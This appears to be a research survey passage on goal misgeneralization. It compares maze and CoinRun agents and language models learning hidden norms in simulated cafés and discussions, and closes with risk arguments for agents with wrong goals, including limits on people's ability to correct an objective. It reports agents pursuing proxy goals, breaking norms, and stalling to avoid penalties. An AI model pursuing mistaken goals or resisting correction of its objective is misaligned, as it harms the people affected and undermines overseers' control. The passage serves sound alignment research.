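Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the cause of the preference. They noticed that the program shrinks each image from 512 to 64 pixels a side before the agent receives it, which makes lines disappear about 50% of the time but gems only about 20%. But visibility alone probably doesn't account for the result. If an agent had no preference, went to whichever object it could see, and picked at random when it could see both or neither, it would take the gem about 65% of the time, well short of 89%.

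To remove the difference in visibility, the researchers built a simpler maze of 5 by 5 squares and redrew the objects in pure colours. A training run now took 40 minutes of processor time instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes. They trained one batch of 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and the mazes it trains on. As before, most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but several equally capable agents had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred it to the gem, while others still preferred the gem.

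The explanation they propose starts from how a computer stores an image, as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel. Its choice of channel makes no difference in training but matters a great deal afterwards. On a plain black background, the objects would appear as follows:

| Object | To an agent that uses only the red channel | To an agent that uses only the green channel |
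|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training target) | Visible | Visible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

An agent that uses only the green channel will go to the gem rather than the red line because it can't detect the red line.

The researchers then trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. An agent's preference for green lines over red ones explained only 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to a red line. This was less than the researchers had expected, and it suggests that the channel was not the only factor. One agent preferred a green line to a red line, and a red line to the yellow gem. The gem was visible in both channels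 and the agent could evidently detect the red line, so shape must have mattered to it as well.

In a larger batch of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek caution that their mazes may be too simple for agents to learn anything general about colour or shape.

### A detector's quirk or a goal

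The argument for calling this a quirk of the detector is that an agent can't reject something it doesn't detect. The agent that used only the green channel didn't reject a red line in favour of a gem, because its detector registered only the gem, which resembled the training target. The reward didn't favour the green channel either, and with another seed the same program might have produced an agent that used the red one.

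Langosco and colleagues class at least one perceptual problem as a loss of capability. In the slides for their conference talk, they illustrate capability failure with a CoinRun agent whose images they had corrupted by changing the contrast. A missing colour channel is also a perceptual problem, but the agent with the missing channel still travels efficiently to a definite place. On their definition, this efficiency, together with low reward, makes the failure one of goals.

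The case for calling it a goal is that the network may contain nothing else that could be the goal. The agent goes to whatever its detector picks out. Saying that it wants yellow lines and mistakes gems for them assumes it has a separate representation of yellow lines, which its training never required. It can be a goal even if it arose by accident, because a goal can come from anywhere. The agent that ranked a red line above a yellow gem also supports this view, since it could detect both and still went to the line.

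The quirk explains more when the agent can't detect the red line. It accounts for why the agent went to the gem and predicts what it will do with a green line. But in these mazes there is no answer to whether the agent treats green brightness as evidence of the target or as the target itself, because it uses its detector for nothing else. The test of ability that Shah and colleagues propose would label the case by whether a little tuning gets the agent to find red lines, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek don't report trying this.

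Misperception and a wrong goal can also occur together. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests, each of which required a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and the test reversed this ratio. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which represented the ones it already had. Collecting surplus keys suggests that it was pursuing keys for their own sake. It chased the displayed keys because it was pursuing keys and also mistook the pictures for keys it could collect.

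### Consistent choices among unfamiliar objects

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used a larger range of objects to test whether a detector's quirk leads to erratic choices when the objects are unfamiliar. Their agents moved through 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with a certain colour (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). They first trained 12 agents on one object each. They then trained copies of each agent on the eight red and black objects, one copy per object, which brought the number of agents to 108. Further agents trained with a distracting object in the maze brought the total to 298.

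For the tests, they added one new colour and two new shapes, which gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent faced each pair in 100 mazes, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if it reached either. They then gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B) / 400))

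If A scores 200 points higher than B, the agent should choose A over B 76% of the time. If B also scores 200 points higher than C, the agent should choose A over C 91% of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the unseen pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. Training did not require this consistency, because the reward never depended on how an agent ranked the objects it wasn't trained to reach.

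This result counts against the view that these agents behave haphazardly outside training. A short list of scores predicts most of their choices, which is roughly what we would want from a behavioural objective. But the scores may not measure how much an agent values each object. Suppose an agent cares only about red crosses and estimates how likely each object is to be one. It will go to a red plus before a blue ring because the red plus looks more like a red cross. An agent that values redness for its own sake could make the same choices. Both agents would choose consistently, but the score could represent a probability in the first and a value in the second. Even a simple detector that responds more strongly to some objects than to others would produce a perfectly consistent ranking.

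### Preferences left over from earlier training

Brown and Young also found that early preferences persist. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross kept strong preferences for blue things and diamonds, although the second stage never rewarded either. When the two targets shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew and the agent learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross learned a much weaker preference for crosses than one trained only on red crosses.

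They explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training raises both until the total is high enough, and then stops. The following is a simplified version with invented round numbers, in which the total has to reach 1.4 and both features gain equally:

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
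| Red diamond only | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.35 |

In the last row, the red cross starts the second stage with a value of 0.7 because it is red. Its value has to rise by only another 0.7, which is split equally between red and cross. The second stage doesn't change the diamond's value. As Brown and Young note, this closely resembles a standard psychological model of conditioning, in which an animal learns little about a new signal if a familiar one already predicts the food.

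The full model allows some features to gain influence faster than others and training on one feature to affect another. Using only an agent's training history, it correctly predicted the preferred object in 79% to 88% of clear-cut pairs, depending on how the researchers counted episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version that considered only the last stage of training was correct in 72% to 77%. A version that ignored the order of the stages was less than one percentage point less accurate than the full model, so what an agent had trained on mattered much more than the order.

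These agents relied more on shape than on colour, the opposite of most agents in the line-and-gem maze. Brown and Young attribute this to a known tendency of convolutional networks, the type of image-processing network they used. But the line-and-gem agents were convolutional too, so the images probably also matter. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone can reverse a preference, so any single agent's ranking might change if it were retrained with a different seed. The averages over many agents are more trustworthy, and the consistency of the rankings doesn't depend on which ranking a seed produces.

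### Two proxies in one CoinRun agent

An agent's choices can't show whether a score stands for a probability or a value, so it makes sense to look inside the agent. The CoinRun agent seems a good candidate because the coin had little influence on its route. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment in which the agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with moved coins, compared with a baseline of 55.50%.

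The agent has an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which predicts reward. In training, the actor learns to aim for what the critic rates highly, so the critic's estimates might reveal the agent's goal. Langosco and colleagues compared these estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

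They then replaced the solid wall at the end of the level with one the agent could walk through. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. If the actor had been pursuing what the critic rated highest, the agent would have stopped there or turned back. Instead, all 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Langosco and colleagues concluded that the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value being at the wall.

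The critic predicts reward, so its output is a belief in the terms used here, and that belief was false whenever the coin was somewhere else. The actor's habit of moving right is closer to a goal, or at least to a fixed way of acting. The false belief didn't control the agent's moves. Correcting the critic after training wouldn't have changed the agent's behavior, because the actor no longer uses the critic's output.

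The evidence about the actor is stronger than the evidence about the critic, because the actor behaved the same way at the wall every time. The space beyond the wall was unfamiliar to both parts, so the critic's lower estimates there may reflect poor extrapolation rather than show that it assigned value to the wall itself.

### An agent that gets stuck

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) applies the term "goal misgeneralization" to an agent that doesn't reach any particular place. The case first appeared in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024). The agent's policy is a decision tree, a short list of if-then rules that a person can read. The agent had to cross a grid to a goal square without stepping into lava. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and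 the lava never moved.

The agent solved this task consistently. When the researchers read its tree, they found it had essentially learned to keep an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall, and to avoid stepping into lava. It had not learned how to get around lava, and it got stuck when they moved the goal and the lava to random positions. They report that neural networks trained on the same task failed in the same way.

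Their label has some merit, since the agent still avoided lava, so it hadn't lost every skill, and its goal could be described as following the wall. But under Langosco and colleagues' definition, an agent with a wrong goal has to act capably and look more like a goal-directed agent than a device with fixed rules. This agent's policy is a set of fixed rules about the squares around it. Orseau and colleagues used a calculation to class a system that turned at walls as a device, and the same calculation would probably give that result here, unless the list of goals included wall-following. Langosco and colleagues also counted CoinRun agents that got stuck as capability failures.

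The researchers tested ability by retraining the agent with random goal and lava positions, after which it solved the new grids. This shows that the training method can produce a capable agent, but not that the original agent could get around lava or recognize the goal square. The original tree suggests that it could do neither, so "capability misgeneralization" is again the better label on the evidence they report.

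The case study is still useful in another way, because researchers could read in the policy which feature controls the agent's moves before running any tests. With most agents, they have to infer this from behaviour. Reading the policy didn't settle whether a rule about walls amounted to a goal, so they still had to decide that.

### Uniforms, signs and lamps

In the mazes, the coloured object was the target itself, whereas the clinic's lamp only indicates that a room is in use. If the clinic hangs a "no entry" sign on an empty room, the sign itself puts the room off limits, so a robot that responds to the sign is responding to the right thing. The sign's colour is still a spurious cue if the clinic also uses signs in other colours. A uniform is more like the lamp, because it indicates that someone is a nurse, but they would still be a nurse in ordinary clothes.

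Suppose the "no entry" signs in the old wing were round and red. In the new wing they are round and blue, and the exit signs are square and red. The robot stops at the exits and drives past the blue signs. This resembles the choice between the line and the gem, except that the clinic's rule determines which sign counts, so the robot has clearly broken a norm, though the reason is less clear. If it detects signs only through the red channel, it can't see a pure blue sign, so we can't say it ignored the sign. If it can report the blue signs correctly when asked but drives past them anyway, its detector is probably not at fault.

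The result for one robot may not hold for another. A second robot, trained by the same program with a different seed, might respond to the shape of the sign and behave perfectly in the new wing, though both robots would have the same clean record from the old wing. Engineers who retrain a robot therefore have to test it again, even if they changed only the seed.

Brown and Young's model also suggests why a robot may fail to learn a better cue that was present during training. If a robot already keeps out of rooms with lit lamps, and then trains in rooms where lit lamps and voices always occur together, the lamps already produce most of the avoidance, so the robot may learn little about voices. This is a conjecture, because their agents learned to approach objects, not to avoid places.

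A robot that gets stuck is easy to misjudge in a different way. If it stops in the corridor because the new doors confuse it, it enters no occupied rooms and has a perfect compliance record. An engineer who looked only at violations would conclude that it had learned the norm, but it complied only because it had stopped making deliveries.

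## What experiments with norm-learning agents show

Li and colleagues count an episode in *NormGym* as a full success only if the agent reaches both of its goals and breaks no norm, so that an agent can't pass just by standing still. Some of their agents did stop moving. Others moved well but broke norms, and the experiments give a fairly clear idea of why.

### Language models learning a hidden norm

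The simulation has 50 norms of four kinds. Access norms restrict places ("nobody may leave through the left door"). Procedure norms restrict how or when an agent moves ("move only on even-numbered turns"). Coordination norms set the shape of a queue, and allocation norms determine who may use which seats, doors or zones, sometimes by the colour of an agent's shirt. The norms are arbitrary so that a language model can't rely on customs described in its training data.

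A newcomer agent spends 200 steps in a simulated café. After each step, it records what it believes the norm is and how confident it is. The researchers then freeze its final belief and put it in the model's prompt for six test episodes, three in the café and three in a place with a different layout.

Each goal adds 10 to the reward, each violation subtracts 20 and each step subtracts 0.1. A test episode lasts at most 100 steps, so even the longest detour subtracts 10, less than one violation. An agent trying to maximize reward therefore has no reason to break a norm it knows if it has a permitted route to its goals. The models' prompt describes the rewards and penalties, so outbidding is an unlikely explanation for their violations.

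The table gives the main results. The reinforcement learner is the better of two network designs at combining full success with compliance in the café.

| Agent | Goals reached, café | Goals reached, new layout | Full success without a violation, café | Full success without a violation, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 96.7% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3% | 83.0% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
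| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the true norm | 99.7% | 97.0% | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 87.7% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Route planner that ignores the norm | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learner, no penalties | 98.3% | 34.3% | 8.7% | 4.0% |
| Reinforcement learner, with penalties | 16.0% | 11.3% | 12.7% | 2.0% |

Claude Opus 5 had no trouble getting around and reached almost all of its goals, but in nearly half of its café episodes it either fell short of full success or broke a norm. People can do better, though the human figure of 88% is generous because it uses the best performance observed on each of 25 norms.

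The most informative comparison is between the two rows for GPT-5.6 Sol, where the model acted on a written norm that was either its own final belief or the true norm. Replacing its belief with the true norm raised its success from 44.0% to 90.7%, so most of its failures came from having the wrong rule rather than from an inability to follow one. The gain was largest for queues, where success rose from 20.8% to 91.7%. The model could join an oddly shaped queue when given a description of its shape, but it rarely worked out the shape by watching.

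The models' written beliefs support the same explanation. A language model scored the accuracy of each belief at every step. For the stronger models, accuracy rose quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off, but the agents kept breaking the norm and being sanctioned. The judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the test, so Li and colleagues asked 30 people to check a sample of its scores. These reviewers agreed with about 70% of the scores and disagreed with about 14%.

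A few failures do look like problems of execution. With the true norm in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 14 of 150 café episodes. It missed only one goal, so at least 13 of the failures involved breaking a rule stated in its prompt. All 14 involved procedure, coordination or allocation norms rather than access norms, and many of these require an agent to keep track of turns or of other agents. The model most likely lost track, although the researchers didn't diagnose these cases individually.

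The change of layout explains few of Claude Opus 5's failures. Its success rate fell by only four percentage points, and most of the failures were already present in the café where it had learned. Those earlier failures aren't misgeneralization, because the agent had never worked out the norm.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results on access norms may be an exception. It succeeded in 25 of 36 episodes in the café but only 16 of 36 in new layouts. When given the true norm, it succeeded in all 36 in both settings, so it could follow these rules in either setting. Its own beliefs about the norms apparently didn't transfer as well. They would fail in this way if they identified a forbidden door by its surroundings in the café, which would be a spurious cue. The researchers don't report whether this happened.

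These figures are much weaker evidence about goals. Because the simulation penalises every violation at once, an agent whose only goal is to avoid penalties benefits just as much from being told the norm as one whose goal is to follow the community's rules. To separate the two, the researchers would have to remove the sanctions or make a violation profitable, and they did neither. The prompt also tells the models their goals and the penalties for violations, so the experiment can't show what a model would aim for without those instructions.

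### Reinforcement learners that waited

Li and colleagues also trained reinforcement learners from scratch, using a separate network for each norm and a million training steps in the café. The learner in the table reached 98.3% of its goals without penalties for violations and collisions. Adding the penalties cut this to 16.0%, while the number of episodes that were both fully successful and compliant rose only from 13 to 19 out of 150.

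The penalised learner spent about 55% of its steps waiting, and in 20% of episodes it only waited. Waiting can be a sensible response to a large penalty and a poorly understood rule. Suppose an agent may move only on even-numbered turns but doesn't know it, and takes a 20-step route to both goals without pausing. It gets a reward of 20 for the goals, a penalty of 2 for the steps and a penalty of 200 for ten violations, for a net score of -182. Standing still for 100 steps would score -10. The penalised learners never fully succeeded on procedure norms.

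When the researchers added a reward for moving closer to the goal, the learner reached 54.7% of its goals in the café, but its rate of full success without a violation fell to 7.3%. The learner was moving again, but its behavior gave no sign that it had already learned a norm and had only been too cautious to use it.

New layouts caused a different problem, capability misgeneralization. Even without penalties to discourage movement, the learner's share of goals reached fell from 98.3% to 34.3%, and the other network's fell from 100% to 23.7%. On access norms, the penalised learner's full successes dropped from 16 of 36 episodes to 3. We can't infer from this drop that it had been avoiding the wrong thing, because an agent that can't find its way will fail whatever it is trying to avoid. The language models are easier to interpret here because their ability to reach goals hardly changed.

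### Telling an agent the facts or the rule

*NormAct* tests whether language models follow norms they already know from ordinary life. Three models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, received pictures of simulated scenes and planned what to do. They reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the unstated norm in 24.7%. A broad reminder, such as a request to follow traffic rules, raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the specific rule raised it to 63.8%.

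One of the tasks closely resembles the clinic robot's. The agent is visiting a friend's house and has to find the friend's ball, which is in someone else's bedroom with the door open. Without a reminder, the models followed the norm against entering someone else's bedroom without permission in one of 150 trials. When the prompt included this norm, they followed it in 107, and also achieved the goal in 71 of those.

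Telling the models in the prompt to use the crosswalk raised compliance only from 37.3% to 38.7% of trials, so ignorance of the rule can't explain most of the violations. The models may have failed to locate the crosswalk or to plan a path along it, which would be a failure of perception or execution.

The researchers also gave Gemini 3 Pro the relevant facts without the rule. In the road task, for example, they told it that a marked crossing was visible between it and its destination. Across all tasks, such descriptions raised its compliance from 21.6% to 67.1%, almost as high as the 70.4% it reached when given the rule. Giving it five general norms retrieved from a large database raised compliance only to 24.5%. This suggests the model had often learned a suitable norm but didn't identify, or didn't use, the features of the scene that made it apply.

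This is a factual problem, but a slightly different one from the mistaken clinic robot's, because Gemini 3 Pro may have overlooked what was in the picture. Some of the descriptions also gave guidance as well as facts. The bedroom description told the agent to consider whether it should go in, even though the door was open. That would also have helped an agent that had recognized the bedroom but given no thought to privacy.

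Stating the rule may likewise have given the planners a goal as well as information. This is a bigger concern in *NormAct* than in *NormGym*, where the models had information about the penalty with or without the true norm. The *NormAct* planners had no penalty to avoid, so their improvement mainly shows that they could comply when asked.

The researchers had a classifier label the reason for each failure. When the prompt stated the rule, failures to infer the norm fell from 47.3% of all trials to 12.5%, while trade-offs between goal and norm rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. The trade-off label also covers agents that gave up the goal in order to comply, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that more agents broke the norm to reach the goal. In one task, where the agent has to ask for directions without interrupting a conversation, agents were putting the norm ahead of the goal. Stating the rule raised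 compliance from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of trials in which the agent both complied and got its directions fell from 56.0% to 42.7%.

### Copying habits along with the rule

An agent can also follow a norm without knowing which part of its behaviour is the norm. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reading the Room* by adding a newcomer to a group of language models that discuss exam questions. The two established members follow a hidden rule about how to write, such as including a lightning-bolt symbol, beginning with "Great question!" or replacing "and" with the invented word "drendal". They share their reasoning with the newcomer only if its last message followed the rule, and otherwise reply "No response."

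The newcomer, a small model (Gemma-3 4B), has a reason to learn the rule because the others' reasoning helps it answer correctly. Remembering earlier discussions wasn't enough, even with a much stronger model, so the researchers added a *normative module*, a separate component that uses a language model to edit the newcomer's messages to fit the community. As the editor, Gemma 4 31B followed the rule 68.5% of the time, averaged over the module designs, and two other models did so about 35% of the time.

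Some of the remaining violations had little to do with understanding the norm, since a model can know that a rule requires an exact count and still miscount. The modules followed rules that required a small insertion, such as a symbol, about 61% of the time. They followed rules that required an exact count, such as using the word "true" exactly twice, 17% of the time.

Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members habits that had nothing to do with the rule. One member might always include a star, for example, and another might use the word "side". The newcomer copied these habits even though nobody excluded it for leaving them out. The combinations of model and module that followed the rule best also tended to copy the most habits, and many combinations copied the habits more often than they followed the rule. Modules that considered which messages had drawn a refusal copied somewhat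 less.

Three of the four module designs write out what they take the norm to be, so the researchers could inspect these descriptions:

- When the rule was to include a lightning bolt, one module wrote that every response must contain a lightning bolt, a star, "side" and the invented word "velmish". It even gave them separate functions, with lightning bolts for paragraphs and stars for secondary points.
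- When the rule was to include a light bulb, another module listed the light bulb and the star, and added that members often use "side" to structure their reasoning.
- When the rule was to include a star, a third module wrote that every response must contain "velmish". It didn't mention the star.

These are mistakes about the rule. A newcomer that follows the first description does everything the community requires, but also does things it doesn't require. One that follows the third will break the norm while believing it is following it. Each module uses its description as the instruction for editing the newcomer's message, so the descriptions have a known effect on behaviour. This makes them better evidence than an explanation a model gives after acting.

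The fourth design, Direct Edit, needs separate treatment because it is prompted to make the message consistent with the communication patterns in earlier transcripts, and those patterns include the habits. When it copies a star, it is following its instructions, so the copying doesn't show that it took the star for a norm.

Copying can also keep a newcomer from learning which parts of a message are unnecessary. Suppose its messages always contain the lightning bolt, the star and "side", and the others always reply. The newcomer then has no evidence that the star is unnecessary. To find out, it would have to send a message with the lightning bolt but no star. The clinic robot had the same problem in the old wing. If a room with a lit lamp had been empty, the robot could not have found out as long as it stayed out of all such rooms.

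### When copying has a cost

A further experiment used new habits that took up space, such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet and setting out the reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps. Messages were limited to 200 words, and both the newcomer and its module were told this. Answer accuracy and compliance with the real rule both fell steeply across nearly all the models and modules, and by more than half with Gemma 4 31B as the editor.

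Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models imitate indiscriminately, unlike preschool children, who copy fewer pointless actions when copying puts them at a disadvantage. But copying despite a disadvantage doesn't show that an agent values the habit for its own sake. If a module believes that the community requires a sonnet and will exclude it for leaving one out, it has good reason to use half its message for one. Under a 200-word limit, that belief would produce the same poor answers as a fixed tendency to copy.

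Giving the module the true rule would help separate these explanations. A module that copied sonnets because it had wrongly inferred that they were required should stop, while one that copied whatever it saw would continue. Wynn and colleagues don't report that test. Their evidence that copying continued under the limit is also partly indirect, because they infer the copying from the fall in performance.

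### Why the distractor tests disagree

These results seem to conflict with Li and colleagues' distractor test in the café, where an irrelevant habit left GPT-5.6 Sol's success unchanged on six of eight norms. The two experiments differ in several ways, however:

| | Café experiment | Discussion experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol, on norms it already followed perfectly | Smaller models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 8B |
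| Sanction | A red X on whoever broke the norm, visible to everyone | No useful reply to the newcomer's whole message |
| Habit | One habit, shared by all the other agents and different in kind from the norm | Habits of individual members, drawn from the same list as the norms |
| What the researchers measured | Reaching the goals without a violation | Copying any of the habits |

The results appear to conflict partly because the experiments use different measures. In the café tests of procedure norms, all the other agents habitually left by the same door. A newcomer that copied this habit but moved only on permitted turns would still get a perfect score. The same behaviour would count as copying in the discussion experiment.

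Li and colleagues also examined the models' final beliefs in their main experiment, which had no added habits, and found many rules that weren't part of the norm. Of the rules Claude Opus 5 wrote down, 43% were spurious and another 29% only repeated information from the prompt. In one case, it described the shape of a queue correctly but added a required exit route and several areas to keep out of. Additions like these may only lengthen an agent's route, so they can go undetected when only success is measured. GPT-5.6 Sol again assigned the labels, and the human check covered only the separate accuracy scores.

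The sanctions probably matter too. While learning, the café newcomer could watch an agent that had the habit but didn't know the norm. When that agent received a red X, the newcomer could see that the habit didn't prevent sanctions. In the discussions, the established members never broke the rule, so only the newcomer drew refusals. Its early messages usually followed neither the rule nor the habits, so it couldn't tell which omission had caused a refusal.

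The habits in the discussions were also easy to mistake for norms, because a star is as plausible a requirement as a lightning bolt. In the café, the clearest interference came from a habit that suggested a plausible rule of its own. The norm forbade using the bottom door, and all the other agents habitually paused after each move. GPT-5.6 Sol took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the rule about the door.

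The choice of model may explain the rest, but nobody has run the same model through both experiments, so the size of each effect is unknown.

### Earlier norm models and learned rewards

Two older lines of work showed how the evidence behind a norm model can make it inaccurate. In 2021, Vinitsky and colleagues built agents that played games in which everyone benefits if enough of them do some work, such as cleaning up one kind of pollution. The agents could punish each other with a beam. Each agent had a classifier that predicted what the group would punish, and the agent received a small bonus for punishing in line with those predictions. The classifier didn't penalise the agent's own violations. Agents learned to comply because being hit by the beam reduced their reward, so they resemble the clinic robot that avoids reprimands.

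Once the agents stopped doing something that the group punished, the classifiers' training data contained no new examples of it, and a network that keeps training can forget behavior that no longer appears in its data. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore stopped training the classifiers after 50 million steps. When they let the classifiers keep learning in the pollution game, the group's total reward rose sharply and then fell.

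The researchers couldn't establish why. The classifiers may have forgotten how to treat freeloaders, who then reappeared. Or agents experimenting at random may have kept punishing the workers, which taught the classifiers to recommend punishing them. Either way, the agents' rewards stayed the same while the classifiers stopped tracking the norm, so the fault was in the norm model rather than in a new goal.

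The classifiers may also have relied on a cue. Agents in these games changed colour according to what they had recently done, and grey usually meant that an agent had been eating without working. The classifier received only a single image. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the first norms may have been as simple as punishing agents of a particular colour. A classifier that learned such a rule would be accurate as long as colour matched conduct, as the lamps matched occupancy in the old wing. The researchers didn't test what happened when colour no longer matched conduct.

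The other line of work concerns rewards learned from people's preferences between examples of behaviour. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that such rewards can depend on features that don't matter. The problem gets worse when irrelevant features are present, when the stated preferences contain errors, and when the learner has information about only part of the situation. Agents trained on these rewards moved into situations unlike the ones the reward had been learned from, where they scored highly on the learned reward and poorly on the true one.

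*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this *reward confusion* and points out that it can make an agent pursue an incorrect goal. In a norm-following agent, the misreading would then be in the norm model. Since the learned reward already scores some behaviour wrongly during training, the agent's conduct is better classed as reward misspecification than as goal misgeneralization.

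### The tests still missing

No published study appears to have run the full set of tests on a single norm-following agent. The existing results come from different agents, so they can't be combined. Evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol had the wrong rule doesn't rule out a wrong goal in a reinforcement learner or in the same model under a different prompt.

The problem also arises for groups of agents. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that different social processes can leave societies of language models in similar states. It proposes making the agents' expectations observable and isolating the mechanisms that shape them.

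A few changes to the café simulation would cover most of the missing tests. After an agent had learned a norm, the researchers could tell it that violations would no longer be sanctioned and see whether it still complied. They could also ask it to judge other agents' moves, which would show whether it could recognize a violation when it had nothing to gain. They had already built a similar judging task, but used it for training.

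To test for outbidding, the researchers would have to increase the penalty for taking the permitted route. Raising the reward for each goal wouldn't work, because the agent can reach its goals without breaking the norm. If the penalty for each step were 3 instead of 0.1, a ten-step detour would total 30, which is more than the penalty of 20 for a violation. If an agent judged other agents' moves correctly and complied at the lower step penalty, but took the forbidden shortcut at the higher one, it would have understood the norm and given it too little weight.

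## How dangerous each kind of failure is

Researchers separate wrong goals from capability failures largely because they consider wrong goals more dangerous. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent pursuing a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach "arbitrarily bad states", while a capability failure risks only accidents. For instance, the agent that skilfully followed the anti-expert scored worse than one that moved at random.

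*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers a planning agent with two learned parts, one that predicts what each action will lead to and one that scores the predicted outcomes. Better predictions should make the agent less likely to fail through incompetence. But if the scoring part is systematically biased, better predictions help the agent reach outcomes that it wrongly scores highly. Improvements that normally help an agent in new situations may then not help, or may even make it more harmful.

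A norm-following agent that has the intended goal but misreads a cue can do as much harm as one with a wrong goal. Neither argument deals with such an agent.

### What "arbitrarily bad" requires

Langosco and colleagues rely on a theorem from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). In that paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond a certain point the robot can increase the ones in its objective only by decreasing the others.

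Their example is a program that ranks posts for users. Its designers value the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The program's objective includes only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose revenue and quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a sum of 16. As the program shifts resources towards revenue and quality, the sum rises to 20, when all four are at 5. The program's own objective can still increase, so it continues until revenue and quality are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The sum is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

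That is a loss but hardly a catastrophe, and in this version the sum can't fall further because no attribute goes below zero. For the result to be arbitrarily bad, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very far. The robot must also keep optimizing until it is close to the best its objective allows, and any large enough change to the world must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable. Under these conditions, optimization eventually pushes the sum below any given level, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough.

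The clinic robot doesn't meet these conditions. Its objective may omit the patients' privacy, but the robot can't interrupt more appointments than there are on its route, and all it gains from an interruption is the shortcut. Once it takes every useful shortcut, further optimization does no more damage. An agent that controlled the clinic's budget would come closer to meeting them, because it could keep moving money away from whatever its objective omitted.

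The theorem is about objectives that designers wrote down incompletely. It should also apply to goals that arise in training, since the proof depends only on what the robot optimizes. But some agents with wrong goals don't optimize in this sense. The CoinRun agent, for example, ran to the right and had nothing left to improve once it reached the end of the level.

A loss is also no longer guaranteed if someone can intervene. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a robot can keep making things better for a person if it wastes no resources and she regularly updates its objective to cover what currently matters most to her. The robot also must not change the world faster than she can react, and it must not stop her from changing the objective. Other researchers have discussed limiting the optimization itself to reduce the risk from misspecified objectives, and *Consequentialist Objectives and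 Catastrophe* (2026) lists several of their works.

Capability failures risk only accidents, but accidents can be severe. A robot that can't detect glass might knock down a patient, and one that stalls in the corridor might delay a drug that somebody urgently needs. The danger is still limited, because an incompetent agent doesn't work around obstacles to a bad outcome. The harm depends mostly on what is nearby when the agent fails.

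### A thousand trips through the new wing

An agent can misjudge a norm and still have all the skills it needs for its task. If the clinic robot's norm model relies on dark lamps, the robot can still drive, use its map and choose routes, so it efficiently reaches the wrong rooms.

Suppose the robot has 1,000 trips to make in the new wing. Each route offers a shortcut through a room with a dark lamp, and 200 of these rooms are in use at the time. As before, a shortcut adds 1 to the score and entering a room in use subtracts 10. The scores below cover only shortcuts and interruptions, not deliveries. In the last two columns, the robot receives accurate readings of which rooms are in use and can use those readings.

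| Robot | Occupied rooms entered | Score | Occupied rooms entered, with readings | Score, with readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls in the corridor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misreads dark lamps | 200 | −1,000 | 0 | 800 |
| Avoids lit lamps | 200 | −1,000 | 200 | −1,000 |

Without the readings, the misreading robot does as much harm as the robot that avoids lit lamps, and both do far more harm than the robot that stalls. Both are competent, while the stalled robot is not. One of the two meant to respect the patients' privacy, but that intention doesn't leave the patients any better off.

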